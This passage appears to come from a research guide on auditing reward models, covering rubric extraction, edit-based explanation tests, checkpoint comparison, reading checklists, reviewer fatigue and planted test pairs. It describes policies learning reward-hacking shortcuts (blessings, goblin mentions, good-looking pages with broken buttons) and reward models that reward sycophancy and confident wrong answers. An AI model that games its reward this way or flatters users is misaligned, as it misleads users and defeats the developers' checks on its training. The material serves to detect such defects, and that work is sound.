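Nobody can read 42,000 pairs, so a short description of what the reward model rewards would be valuable. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced OpenAI's ARGO, which produces such a description in the form of a rubric. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a second model, the judge, uses each rubric to choose between pairs of responses. A rubric scores higher when the judge's choices are closer to the reward model's, and reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics.

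The results are easy to read and sometimes alarming. The rubric for a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and listed a preference for accepting the user's premise. The rubric for a reward model that compared web pages put most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one example, the model preferred a page with broken buttons because it looked better. A reader could find this missing requirement in the rubric without opening a web page.

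A summary may leave out the defect the reviewer needs to find. Michaud and colleagues raised this objection in 2020 against an earlier method that fitted a simplified model to a reward function. ARGO's measured fidelity lends the objection some support. On new pairs from ordinary users, the judge with a rubric agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reviewer who applied the rubric exactly as the judge did would therefore mispredict the reward model's choice in about a quarter of comparisons.

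Rubrics are especially likely to omit rare defects. If the hypothetical reward model's bonus for answers ending with a date decides one comparison in a thousand, mentioning it could raise a rubric's agreement with the model by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the search is unlikely to include it. The search can also lose details that earlier rubrics contained. Early rubrics for a second reward model, trained on experts' choices, had specific penalties for invented references and false claims of having looked something up. Later rubrics agreed better with the reward model and had dropped most such rules, partly because the judge easily misapplied them.

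Another way to check an explanation is to edit the response and see whether the score changes. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the features that made one response outscore another, then tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the explanation is that the higher-scoring answer responds directly before adding context. As the explanation predicted, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

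Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both edits, so most failed. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for untrained GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. Faulty rewriting could account for some failures, although two language models rated a sample of the rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average.

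The same explanations did much better on an easier test, in which a language model read an explanation and picked the response that matched it. It picked the higher-scoring response in 82% to 92% of cases. Most explanations therefore describe a real difference between the two responses, but fewer than half describe something that reliably changes the score. A reviewer who reads the explanations without the edits can't tell which ones do.

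Even an explanation that passes both edits can omit what matters. One prompt in the paper asks for the solution of 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, which is *v* = −1. The higher-scoring response works through the steps and arrives at 24, while the lower-scoring one just states 4. All three explanations passed, but they concern presentation, such as giving a step-by-step solution. Someone who read only these would conclude that the reward model favors clear working, and would have to read the responses to see that it gave 4.8 points to clear working that was wrong.

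Explanations are still useful for finding surface biases. He and colleagues used just 50 pairs to extract six suspicious patterns, including padding and restating the user's details. They retrained the reward model on examples that countered these patterns, and its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations contributed perhaps 2.5 points.

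Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so reviewers can read that reasoning too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that such models can reach correct judgements for incorrect reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing the reasoning behind correct verdicts with reference judgements. They found that sound reasoning predicts the results of later policy training beyond what accuracy alone predicts. Reviewers should therefore read the reasoning behind some correct verdicts as well as the wrong ones. However, a match with the reference does not prove that the written reasoning produced the verdict. Only a test such as editing the response can show what changes the verdict.

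### Policy outputs from several points in training

Once a policy has exploited an unlisted correlation, reviewers who read only the finished policy's answers can mistake a shortcut that appears in nearly all of them for the model's ordinary style. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a single response may look fluent, and that the shortcut is visible only when someone compares outputs from early and late training checkpoints.

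The researchers tested this with biases they introduced themselves. In each of eight training runs, a second judge added a bonus for one feature, such as a blessing or a sentence praising the response. They tracked the reward with and without the bonus to find when the policy began to exploit it. The policy did so in six runs, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

They then gave the outputs to several automated detectors without revealing the bonus. One kind read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed three of the six shortcuts. Another, an AI agent, compared early outputs with late ones, formed a hypothesis and then narrowed down the step. It found all six shortcuts, and its best version placed five of them within 16 steps of the reference date. The agent could also run calculations and read any number of outputs, so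 comparing checkpoints may not fully explain its better results.

A person can follow the same procedure on a smaller scale. Suppose 1 in 20 answers ends with a blessing at the start of training and 15 in 20 do at the end. The reviewer checks answers from the midpoint of training, then from the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and reads closely around the step where blessings start to become more common. The first sample should come from the untrained policy, because two of the six shortcuts were already established before step 100.

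Nobody has measured how well people detect shortcuts unaided. Five of the researchers labelled 120 responses for how strongly a shortcut was present, without knowing which stage of training each came from, and pairs of them gave the same label 85% of the time on average. But they knew which shortcut to look for, so their agreement is little evidence of how well they would have detected it otherwise.

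Outputs can show bad behaviour but often leave its cause unclear. As Michaud and colleagues point out, the cause may be a bad reward or training that failed to optimise a good one. Comparing the reward scores of paired outputs can distinguish the two. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Staff compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained these words with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The published part of the personality's prompt asks for playful language but doesn't mention creatures, so reading it would not have exposed the defect.

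Policy outputs also don't show defects that the policy hasn't found. In two of the eight runs by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the bonus was present throughout but the policy never exploited it, probably because the rewarded feature was rare in that kind of task. A reviewer of those outputs would have seen nothing wrong, though a longer run or a different policy might still have found the bonus.

### Matching the material to the defect

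A team with limited time should read the grader code and rubric in full before training, since both are short and repairs take little work at that stage. Scored pairs are the best material for finding known surface biases. To find unlisted correlations, the team has to set aside time to compare checkpoints once it has a policy, even a small one from a trial run. No study has measured detection rates for all these materials on one reward model, so the entries in the table are judgements based on the evidence above.

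| Material | Code and configuration errors | Wrong or missing requirements | Known surface biases | Unlisted correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader code and configuration | Visible | Visible only in written tests and rules | Hidden if learned | Hidden |
| Rubrics | Hidden | Wrong items visible, missing items easy to overlook | Visible only if an item rewards one | Hidden |
| Preference data | Mostly hidden | Visible where the two responses differ | Visible if labellers had the bias, hidden if the starting model did | Some visible when software counts features across the dataset |
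| Scored response pairs | Sometimes visible as absurd scores | Visible if a pair tests the requirement | Visible | Hidden unless a pair happens to vary the feature |
| Explanations of scores | Mostly hidden | Broad omissions visible | Often visible, but edits must confirm them | Mostly hidden, especially rare ones |
| Policy outputs from several checkpoints | Visible if exploited | Visible if exploited | Visible if exploited | Visible if exploited |

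## Checklists and other ways of reading

Two reviewers can find different defects in the same rubric, partly because they read it differently. Since the 1990s, software engineers have run experiments to test whether written guidance helps reviewers find more defects. The results conflict, for reasons that matter to anyone writing a checklist for a reward model.

### Four ways to read one rubric

In ad hoc reading, reviewers receive the material without guidance. In checklist reading, they also receive a list of questions, usually yes-or-no questions. Scenario-based reading replaces the list with step-by-step instructions for a narrower job, such as looking for one class of defect. In perspective-based reading, a form of scenario-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of a stakeholder in the product, such as a tester or a user.

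Take a fuller version of the earlier rubric for summaries of medicine leaflets:

- 3 points if the summary states the dose
- 3 points if it lists the common side effects and says when to see a doctor
- 2 points if it is in plain language

It still doesn't require the dose to be correct, and its second item joins two conditions.

The defects an ad hoc reader finds depend on the reader's background. A pharmacist would probably notice the problem with the dose, and someone who has built graders might notice the double condition.

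A checklist might include the questions "Does each item test a single condition?" and "Does any item reward length or formatting?" The first question reveals an item that combines two conditions. But if no question covers factual accuracy, a reviewer can answer every question carefully and still approve a rubric that gives full marks to a response recommending a dangerous dose.

A scenario for missing requirements could instruct the reader to list every way a summary might harm a patient, then find the item that penalizes each one. A wrong dose would be near the top of that list, and the reader would find no item for it. But the instructions would not lead the reader to the double condition.

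In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes a different role. One might act as a tester, write a few summaries, score them by hand, and find that a summary with ten times the right dose would get 8 out of 8. Another might read as a patient who wants to know when to call a doctor, and notice that a summary could get credit for the second item without saying when to call.

Scenario-based and perspective-based reading require reviewers to produce something, such as a list of harms or a set of test cases. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, argue that this work improves understanding and leaves a record that others can check. They also point out that checklists are usually based on past defects, so reviewers who use them may miss whole classes of defect that nobody has recorded.

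### Experiments on scenarios and perspectives

In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili had students inspect software requirements documents using scenarios, checklists or ad hoc reading. The scenario readers had the highest detection rate. They were better at finding the defects their scenarios targeted, and no worse at finding others. Checklist readers did no better than ad hoc readers. Porter and Votta repeated the comparison with professionals in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, and scenarios again did better. Two other student experiments did not confirm the advantage. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, a pooled analysis of all five experiments favoured scenarios, but its estimate of the effect was imprecise.

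Their own study tested perspective-based reading of code, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in three runs of 20. It was a quasi-experiment, because the developers attended in existing training groups. Each developer inspected one piece of C code with a one-page checklist of 27 questions and another piece with a scenario. The researchers combined two developers' findings into a team result. In the perspective-based teams, one member read as a code analyst, writing out what each function did and comparing that with the specification. The other read as a tester, making up test cases and working through the code by hand. The code modules had 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 known defects, mostly planted.

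Average team detection rates ranged from 58% to 78%. The perspective-based teams did better in all three runs, and the published effect sizes imply a gain of roughly 9 to 15 percentage points. The p-values were 0.007, 0.10 and 0.02 (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good). Combining the runs gives a p-value of about 0.001. The paper reports 0.000016, but that figure corresponds to two degrees of freedom, and the paper's method calls for six.

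This is the best evidence that a reading method can raise the detection rate for code, but some of the gain may come from the division of labour. Two people with different instructions probably duplicate less of each other's work than two people with the same checklist. The developers also had a specification that the researchers treated as free of defects, and reviewers of a reward model have no such specification. The study had no ad hoc group, so it can't show whether using the checklist was better than using no method.

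When asked which method was easiest, 34 of the 60 developers chose the checklist and 11 chose perspectives. But the perspective-based teams spent less time per defect found, even though their individual readers took longer in two of the three runs.

### Experiments on checklists

*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) tested whether a checklist is better than nothing. Twenty final-year students, ten with a checklist and ten without, used an online tool for shared inspection to examine a 156-line Java program with 18 planted errors. The paper reports no significant difference in detection between the two groups (p = 0.267).

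That test had little chance of finding a difference, because it compared four team averages per group instead of ten individual scores. In the individual scores, which the paper also reports, the ad hoc readers found an average of 46% of the errors and the checklist readers 33%. A standard t-test on these scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the data favour the students without a checklist. The checklist readers also finished sooner, after an average of 42 minutes compared with 59. They may have stopped once they had answered the checklist's questions. Both groups raised about three false alarms per person.

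In *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, Hatton (2008) analysed a much larger industrial data set of 308 inspections by engineers over three years and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved the inspections. Individuals found about 53% of the faults on average, almost the same as the 52% that Wagner cites for single readers. The number of faults they found per hour varied by a factor of ten.

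The most informative recent experiment separates the effect of a checklist from the effect of directing reviewers' attention to security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a code change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that exposed sensitive information and an encryption method that attackers can break. A control group received no special instructions, and a second group heard that the researchers were interested in security. A third group also received a security checklist, and a fourth received a shorter one tailored to the change and its vulnerabilities.

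Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Neither checklist added a significant improvement, even though the people who wrote the tailored one knew what the vulnerabilities were. The reviewers seem to have had the knowledge they needed but hadn't been thinking about security. Asking a team reviewing a reward model to "look for ways to score highly without doing the task" may therefore achieve much of what a long checklist would.

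### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the quality of the checklists. The first question on the Bosch checklist was whether all variables had been declared before use. A C compiler normally catches that error. The researchers had asked for planted defects that compilers could not detect, so the question was unlikely to reveal any. A better list might have narrowed the gap. In an experiment on design diagrams that Akinola and Osofisan cite, checklist readers found 70% of the defects and perspective-based readers 69%.

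A modest benefit from a checklist is hard to detect when one engineer finds faults ten times as fast as another. Laitenberger and colleagues reduced this problem by having every developer use both methods. Experience may also change the size of the benefit, since a novice may not know how to answer a question like "Are all constants used correctly?"

The third factor is how many of the defects are on the list. A checklist raises attention to the defects it covers and may lower attention to the rest. Suppose a grader has 20 defects and an ad hoc reader would find 45% of them, or 9, while a checklist raises the detection rate to 60% for listed defects and lowers it to 30% for the others. If the list covers 15 of the 20, the reader finds 10.5 on average. If it covers only 5, the reader finds 7.5, fewer than without the checklist. Two experiments with equally good readers could therefore reach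 opposite conclusions about whether checklists help.

There is little direct evidence that checklists make reviewers miss unlisted defects. The students' lower score with a checklist may reflect this effect, but they also spent less time reading. In the 1995 experiment, scenario readers were no worse at finding defects outside their scenarios, so focused reading doesn't always have this effect. The risk is still greater for a reward model than for ordinary code, because a reward model can rely on correlations that the checklist doesn't include.

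Given these results, using a checklist is no reason to raise the 45% starting rate. Giving reviewers different active tasks might justify adding 10 percentage points for errors in readable code, though that figure comes from two-person teams at one company.

### Why omissions are easy to miss

A rubric can include a wrong item (an error of commission) or leave out a necessary one (an error of omission). Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, measured detection of each kind separately. Their reviewer was the language model GPT-4o, and it read a short synthetic economics paper. The detection rates therefore don't carry over to people reading rubrics, but the way the model failed is still instructive.

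The researchers made 33 flawed versions of the paper. In 22 they rewrote a section to describe a faulty study design, and in the other 11 they deleted the section that gave the evidence for an assumption. For each of eleven points in a rubric, the system searched the paper for relevant passages and then judged whether the evidence was adequate. Across three runs, it caught 86% to 91% of the faulty designs but only 45% of the deletions.

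For all six omissions it missed, the system's search found no relevant passage and the system returned "unknown". When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model the section in question, which was now empty, it flagged all 11 omissions, but the rate of false alarms on the unflawed paper rose from 0.09 to 0.21.

A human reader who looks for an item on factual accuracy and finds none can make the same mistake by marking the question "not applicable". The checklists in the experiment by Braz and colleagues let reviewers answer "irrelevant". On a checklist for graders, "nothing found" should count as a failure until someone explains why the requirement isn't needed.

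Working through a list one question at a time may also help. Given the full paper and no search step, GPT-4o caught 29 of the 33 flaws when it considered each question separately and 24 when it considered all eleven at once. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

### Known biases in current reward models

Checklists work best for surface biases. Fein and colleagues measured how strong several of the known biases remain in five reward models. Checklists are also easy to give to reviewers. For example, the annotators who screened programming tasks for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark worked from a written rubric.

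The sycophancy test used only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer highest, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The five models preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, and the top model in the public ranking did so in 31%. Every model also favoured some positions in a list of answer options over others, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

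The tests for overconfidence compared four versions of an answer. A sound reward model that knows the subject should rank them as follows:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five models broke the last part of this rule, scoring a wrong answer stated flatly significantly higher than the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Rewards also rose or fell slightly with how closely a response matched the writing style of particular language models, a bias that few checklists would have included. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

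To check for biases like these, a reviewer has to turn each question on the list into a test that someone can run.

### Turning questions into paired tests

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, show how to do this for a search agent, a model that looks up documents and answers with citations. Its reward formula adds points for the quality of the answer and its evidence and subtracts points for misconduct. In each test, they took a logged answer, made one exact change that broke a rule, and scored both copies. The reward passed only if the edited copy scored lower, so a tie was a failure. They included a pair only if the original followed the rule and the edited copy broke it, because an original that already broke it would have made the test meaningless.

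One edit deleted the agent's searches but kept its answer, and another replaced a citation with an invented one. The reward passed both tests on all 593 questions. A third edit replaced a citation with a real document that the agent had never retrieved. The edited copy scored at least as high as the original in 4.3% of cases. When the researchers tried up to eight replacement documents per answer and kept the one with the highest reward, the failure rate rose to 6.7%.

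The formula already had a weak penalty for this fault. Strengthening it reduced the observed failures to zero, but zero failures in a sample does not mean a failure rate of zero. With no failures in *n* independent questions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 593 questions this is 0.5%. For 60 questions it is almost 5%, so a short test without a failure is weak evidence.

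A larger set of penalties did worse than the single stronger one, with a failure rate of 3.4% for the most successful edits. In one case, the edited copy scored 0.81 points above the original under the old reward. The stronger penalty took 1.2 points off the copy, leaving it 0.39 behind. But the larger set also penalised the original by 0.8 points for citing a passage that the benchmark's annotators had not marked as supporting the answer. The edit removed that citation and so avoided the penalty, which put the worse copy 0.41 points ahead. A reviewer who checked each penalty separately could have approved them all and missed this combined effect.

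These tests measure what the reward prefers, but a policy may seldom produce the behaviour they test for. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with the stronger penalty, the penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 training attempts. The quality of the evidence improved somewhat, but the policy committed this fault no less often than one trained on the old reward.

The method is harder to apply to a learned reward model that scores free text, because rewriting a paragraph to sound less certain may also change its length and clarity, while replacing a document's identifier changes nothing else. Someone should read a sample of the edited responses before trusting the result.

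### A worked checklist

The checklist below is for a medical question-answering system that uses a learned reward model, a rubric and a small amount of grader code. The tests for length, hedging, agreement and position follow Fein and colleagues, and the test for sources follows Liu and colleagues. The numerical limits are illustrative, and a team should choose its own before it sees any scores.

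| Item | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | Write a correct dose in ten acceptable notations, and submit an empty response as well. | All ten get full credit and the empty response gets none. |
| Missing requirements | Before opening the rubric, list what a safe answer must contain and must avoid. Then look for a matching item for each entry. | Every entry has a matching item. "Nothing found" is a failure. |
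| Factual accuracy | Change a correct dose to a dangerous one and leave the rest alone. Place some of the errors in the last paragraph. | The edited copy scores lower in every pair. |
| Length | Compare a correct answer with a wrong one. Pad the correct answer to nearly three times its length and compare again. | The share of pairs that the correct answer wins changes by at most 3 percentage points in either direction. |
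| Hedging | Score correct and wrong answers, each with and without an expression of doubt. | The scores follow the four-part ranking for at least 95% of prompts. |
| Agreement with the user | Take questions that the model ranks correctly and add a wrong suggestion from the user. | The correct answer still scores higher in at least 95% of cases. |
| Position | Move the correct option through every place in a multiple-choice list. | Accuracy in each position is within 3 percentage points of the average. |
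| Sources | Replace a cited source with a real one that the system never opened. | The edited copy scores lower in every pair. Ties are failures. |

All five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues would fail the checklist item on agreement, since even the best one favored the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases. A team should expect failures when it runs the checklist and should record each one as a defect found.

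Only the checklist item on missing requirements depends on what the reviewer happens to think of. For the others, the detection rate depends mainly on how many pairs the team runs and how well they represent the prompts the policy will receive. Automated search is more useful for finding correlations that are not on the list. Reviewers should also read the material once before using the checklist. No experiment described here tested that order, but it takes only one extra reading, and reviewers may notice something before the list narrows their attention.

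## Review speed, fatigue and rare defects

Reviewers with good instructions can still miss defects because they read too fast, lose concentration during a session, have too many reviews to do, or see defects so seldom that they stop expecting them. These causes need different remedies, although people often call them all fatigue. For example, a break won't help a reviewer who has stopped expecting defects because the previous 200 items were sound.

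### Reading speed

The usual advice is to read no more than 200 lines of code an hour. The best evidence for it comes from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a training method in which developers log their time and defects and review their own work. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of PSP records, covering 371 and 246 programs. They found that review speed was a significant factor in the share of defects removed, even after allowing for the developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from PSP courses, gives 53% for design reviews.

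These are correlations, because the developers chose their own speed. Adjusting for ability makes it less likely that they arise only because better developers read more slowly. But finding more defects also lowers the measured speed, because reviewers have to stop and record them. In the student experiment on checklists, the group that found more errors also read more slowly, at about 160 lines an hour compared with about 220. This fits the advice too, but the groups differed in method as well as speed.

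Many programmers know a different set of limits, from a study of reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells code-review software. An article on CM Crossroads gives 200 lines as a good limit for one review (an amount of code, unlike the PSP figure, which is a speed), 400 as the absolute maximum, and 500 lines an hour as the top speed. A blog post by Conley quotes the finding that defect density was below average in 87% of cases when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour.

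Defect density in that study is the number of defects found per line, so a low figure could mean that the reviewer missed defects or that the code had few. People also have good reason to read simple code quickly, so the vendor data can't show how many defects fast readers miss. The PSP limit is better for grader code. At that rate, reviewing a 1,000-line script would take at least five hours.

### Decline during a session

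Review tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether this order affects which defects reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. A random draw decided which defect came first.

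One defect was a corner case. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did, a 64% reduction in the odds. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the United Kingdom. 52% of participants found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

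Many programmers recognise a missing "break" on sight, but to find the corner-case defect they have to compare the code with its documentation. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this extra effort explains the different results, though they did not test this. If they are right, position matters more in the review of a reward model, because the reviewer has to compare almost every response with an idea of what a good one would be.

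Because position was drawn at random, it probably caused the difference in corner-case results. Whether the participants were tired is less clear. They may have been hurrying to finish, since they had the last file on screen for an average of 6.09 minutes, compared with 8.58 for the first. 73% said that position had not influenced whether they found the corner case.

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 138 open-source projects. Files listed later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. This analysis is correlational, and many of the comments it counts have nothing to do with defects.

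Conley draws on the Cisco study to advise stopping after an hour. That may be sensible, but the experiment found a decline across five files of only 44 to 63 lines each, so a short session is not enough to prevent it. Giving each reviewer the items in a different random order at least keeps the same items from always coming last.

### Accumulated workload

People cite *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) on overworked reviewers, although it does not measure workload directly. The study compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Google's Chromium OS project. The researchers gathered the two groups separately, the first by searching review comments for security terms and the second by tracing reported bugs back to the reviews that had approved them, so the 516 successes out of 890 do not amount to a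 detection rate of 58%.

Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch the defect (odds ratio 0.99, where 1 means no effect). Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may become less careful or have less time for each review, or that finding security defects may take skills that ordinary reviewing does not teach. Another possible explanation is that the project sends its most experienced reviewers the hardest changes.

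The variable counts every review in a person's history. Someone who did 2,000 reviews over eight years scores higher than someone who did 300 last month, although the second person is more likely to be overloaded. The result is therefore a poor basis for limiting weekly reviews and no reason to avoid experienced reviewers. Using AI may not reduce the load, since Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI-assisted review can add checking work.

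Other results from Chromium OS are more useful for planning. The odds of catching a defect fell with each additional directory in a change (odds ratio 0.76) and were higher for reviewers who had done a larger share of the file's past reviews (odds ratio 1.83). Both are correlations, and changes that touch many directories may be harder to review for other reasons. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of dangerous functions in the sample but only 9 of 81 failures to check input. The real difference is probably smaller, because the search terms for caught defects included the names of dangerous functions. Still, it is plausible that, as Paul and colleagues found, reviewers tend to catch defects visible in a few lines and miss those that require wider context or running the code.

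### Missing defects because they are rare

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of disease, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also appears when targets are less rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets at a prevalence of 50% and 40% at a prevalence of 10%.

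Older vigilance research used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener's image stays in view until the screener moves on. A pair of responses also stays in view, so the newer experiments are closer to reward model review.

The effect also seems to occur in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in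 routine work.

The cancers were the same, but the setting changed along with the prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues considered the ideal experiment impossible because doctors would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer. Their result strongly supports the laboratory findings, but it can't isolate the effect of rarity.

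People can miss a target because they can't tell it from a harmless item or because they want more evidence before flagging it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, separated these two causes by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (a very large standardised effect of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The effect was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. The estimate of its size is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

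Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% target prevalence and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of the misses.

Rarity may especially increase the chance that reviewers miss defects nobody has listed. *How did I miss that?* had observers search for specific targets and for anything in a broad category. When the category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific ones. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common. A reviewer who looks for answers with a wrong dose, and also for anything else the model should not reward, is likewise combining a specific target with a very broad category.

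### Planted targets as a remedy

Adding known targets to a search task makes targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had people look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Randomly mixing in 50 more trials that all contained a T raised the overall share to 25%. With these trials added, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms.

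The benefit extended only to targets like the planted ones. In a second experiment, 160 participants looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter planted most often but did not make them inspect more items, which may explain why the benefit was limited. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, rather than from the feedback people received on planted trials.

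*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports, less encouragingly, that adding known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A person working alone might still benefit, but the result is a reason not to treat planted defects as a substitute for a second reader.

### From lines of code to scored pairs

A reward model has no line count, so review speed needs other units. The natural ones are scored pairs of responses for a learned reward model, items for a rubric, and environments (a task, its starting files and its tests) for a test suite. Nobody has validated an hourly limit for any of these. A pair can be two one-line answers or two 2,000-word reports, so a team should time its reviewers on a sample of its own material. It could also assign reviewers at random to a fast or a slow pace and compare how many planted defects they find, a comparison missing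 from the PSP data.

The evidence on order carries over fairly well to reward model review, since it comes from people reading text on a screen and comparing it with a stated intention. The evidence on rarity carries over less well, because it comes from pictures and letters, and judging a pair of responses is partly a matter of classification. When people classify things without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect and lead them to count borderline cases as members of the rare category, as Caruso and colleagues explain. Reviewers of reward models seldom learn straight away whether they were right, so this could happen to them. A reviewer who has seen no real defect in 200 pairs might start flagging slightly stiff phrasing, which would add false alarms instead of misses.

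Rarity also affects the 45% starting rate, which comes from experiments on small programs in which faults were common. In the mammogram study, making targets rare reduced the share found from 88% to 70%, a loss of about a fifth. In the letter search with a hit rate of 58%, the loss was nearly a third. If scored pairs behave similarly, a reviewer who would find 45% of common defects would find roughly 31% to 36% of rare ones. This discount is a guess for scored pairs and does not apply to a short script that a reviewer reads in full.

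### A schedule for 600 pairs

Suppose one reviewer has to check 600 pairs of medium-length answers for cases where the worse answer got the higher score, and that 2% of the pairs, or 12, reveal a defect. In sessions of 20 pairs, about two sessions in three would contain no defect. The schedule below adds planted pairs so that fewer sessions are without one.

| Setting | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
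| Planted pairs | 120, or one for every five real pairs | Ratio in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues |
| Share of pairs with a defect | 132 of 720, or 18% | Arithmetic |
| Time per pair | 2 minutes | Assumption, to be replaced by the team's own timings |
| Session | 24 pairs in 48 minutes | Below the one-hour limit from vendor data |
| Total | 30 sessions, or 24 hours of reading | Arithmetic |
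| Calendar | Two sessions a day for 15 working days | Judgement, since no study here tested daily limits |
| Order | Random, with a new order for each reviewer | Position effect in Fregnan and colleagues |
| Feedback | None until the review is over | Feedback after every item made the rarity effect larger in Caruso and colleagues |

To plant a pair, a colleague outside the review takes two responses that the reward model ranked correctly and swaps their displayed scores, so that the worse response appears to have scored higher. The colleague keeps a list of the swaps and removes those pairs from the findings, so that nobody tries to fix a defect that doesn't exist.

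The number of planted pairs should vary between sessions. If every session had four, a reviewer who had found four would have little reason to keep looking. Shuffling all 720 pairs together varies the number, with most sessions containing two to six planted pairs. If the material covers unrelated subjects, such as medicine and tax law, the team can shuffle within each subject to spare the reviewer constant switching.

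The defects the team plants will influence which ones the reviewer notices. One reasonable mix is 20 pairs for each of five known problems: dangerous factual errors, padding, false confidence, agreement with a mistaken user, and citations of sources the system never opened. The other 20 pairs could each have a different oddity, such as a blessing at the end or triple spaces between words. Meeting new kinds of defect might keep the reviewer alert to unlisted ones, but no experiment has tested this, and the T and O results give reason to doubt that it would help much.

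A team that can't spend 24 hours on review should reduce the number of pairs before the time spent on each one. It can also choose pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the human labels. Defects should be more common among these, so the team needs fewer planted pairs, but it will miss any defect that the labellers shared.

The planted pairs can later help estimate the detection rate, and during the review they give a rough check on fatigue. The team can compare how many the reviewer found in the first and second halves of the sessions. With about 60 planted pairs in each half and a detection rate near 70%, a drop in that rate of less than about 16 percentage points could be chance. A larger drop would be a good reason to shorten the remaining sessions.

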